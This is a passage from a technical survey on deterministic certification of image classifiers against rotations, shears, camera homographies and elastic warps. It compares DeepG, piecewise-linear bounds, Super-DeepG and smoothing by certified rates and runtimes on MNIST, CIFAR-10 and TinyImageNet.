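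Deterministic certificates against changes in pixel values have since reached much larger networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks whose output can't change faster than their input, so the winning class's lead directly gives a certificate. It scales this design to one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. The certified distances are still too short for warps. In the earlier 224 × 224 half-black, half-white photograph, shifting the edge by $s$ pixels changes the picture by a distance of about $26s$, so a certified distance of 1 covers a shift of about 0.04 pixels.

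### Rotations and other families with few parameters

Ruoss and colleagues advise against their method for rotations, because even a small rotation moves the outer pixels too far. On a digit, a limit of 0.4 pixels allows a rotation of about 1.7°, ignoring pixels that move out of the frame. They also mention a large flow near the centre of rotation, but the shifts of a rotation vary linearly with position and neighbouring ones differ by at most $\sin\theta$ everywhere, or 0.17 at 10°, so the real obstacle is the displacement. They suggest giving their ranges to DeepG, which would cover an elastic warp followed by a rotation.

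DeepG treats each pixel's brightness as a curve over the rotation angle. It samples the curve, fits a straight line below the samples, and uses a limit on how fast brightness can change with the angle to lower the line until it is also below the curve between samples. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses two lines on each side, which follow a bent curve more closely, and passes them to a mixed-integer verifier. On 50 digits and a small convolutional network, this raised the share certified against rotations of up to 10° from 20% to 48%, and against a shear of 0.2 from 18% to 50%. In a CIFAR-10 test that combined a 2° rotation with a 2% shear, the rate rose from DeepG's 54.2% to 66.0%, but most of that gain came from the verifier, which reached 65.0% with single lines.

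Batten and colleagues think splitting the range of angles into many pieces takes too much computation, since each piece needs its own run of the verifier. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, split the range this way on a graphics card, replacing DeepG's linear programs with a formula. Their tool, Super-DeepG, certified 98 of 100 digits against rotations of up to 30° in 0.40 seconds each, using pieces of 1°. DeepG took 211 seconds for the same result, though on an older processor without a graphics card. The two-line method certified 91 in 28 seconds each, using pieces of 6°.

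On CIFAR-10, the deterministic method Super-DeepG certified 65% of 100 images against rotations of up to 10°, taking 1.9 seconds per image. Using smoothing, Li and colleagues certified 70.6% of 500 images against the same rotations. The deterministic result now comes close to the smoothing result, and both cover an image attacker. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images against rotations of up to 5° on a network without geometric training.

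*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the two-line method to the change in a flat object's appearance when the camera moves. Such a change keeps straight lines straight, so it isn't elastic either. The certified rates are lower, at 25% of digits and 7% of CIFAR-10 images when the camera turns sideways by up to 5°. For a network that judges whether a runway is visible, the method certified 16% of test images against camera movements of 10 cm and 1% against rotations of 1°.

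All three methods cover families of transformations with few parameters. The splitting that made Super-DeepG fast is impractical for full displacement fields, because halving the range of each of the 1,568 shift components on a digit would give $2^{1568}$ pieces.

The cosine family, with eight coefficients, lies between these extremes. DeepG's argument requires only a limit on how fast a pixel's brightness changes with each parameter, which is easy to find here. In the direct form of the family, changing a coefficient by one pixel moves a reading position by at most one pixel, so the brightness changes by at most the largest difference between neighbouring pixels. A deterministic certificate for this elastic family would cover an image attacker, which the smoothing certificate cannot do because of its residue. But cutting each of the eight ranges into four parts gives 65,536 pieces. At about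 0.1 seconds per piece, Super-DeepG's speed for CIFAR-10 rotations, one image would take almost two hours, and bounds in eight parameters are probably slower to compute than bounds in one.
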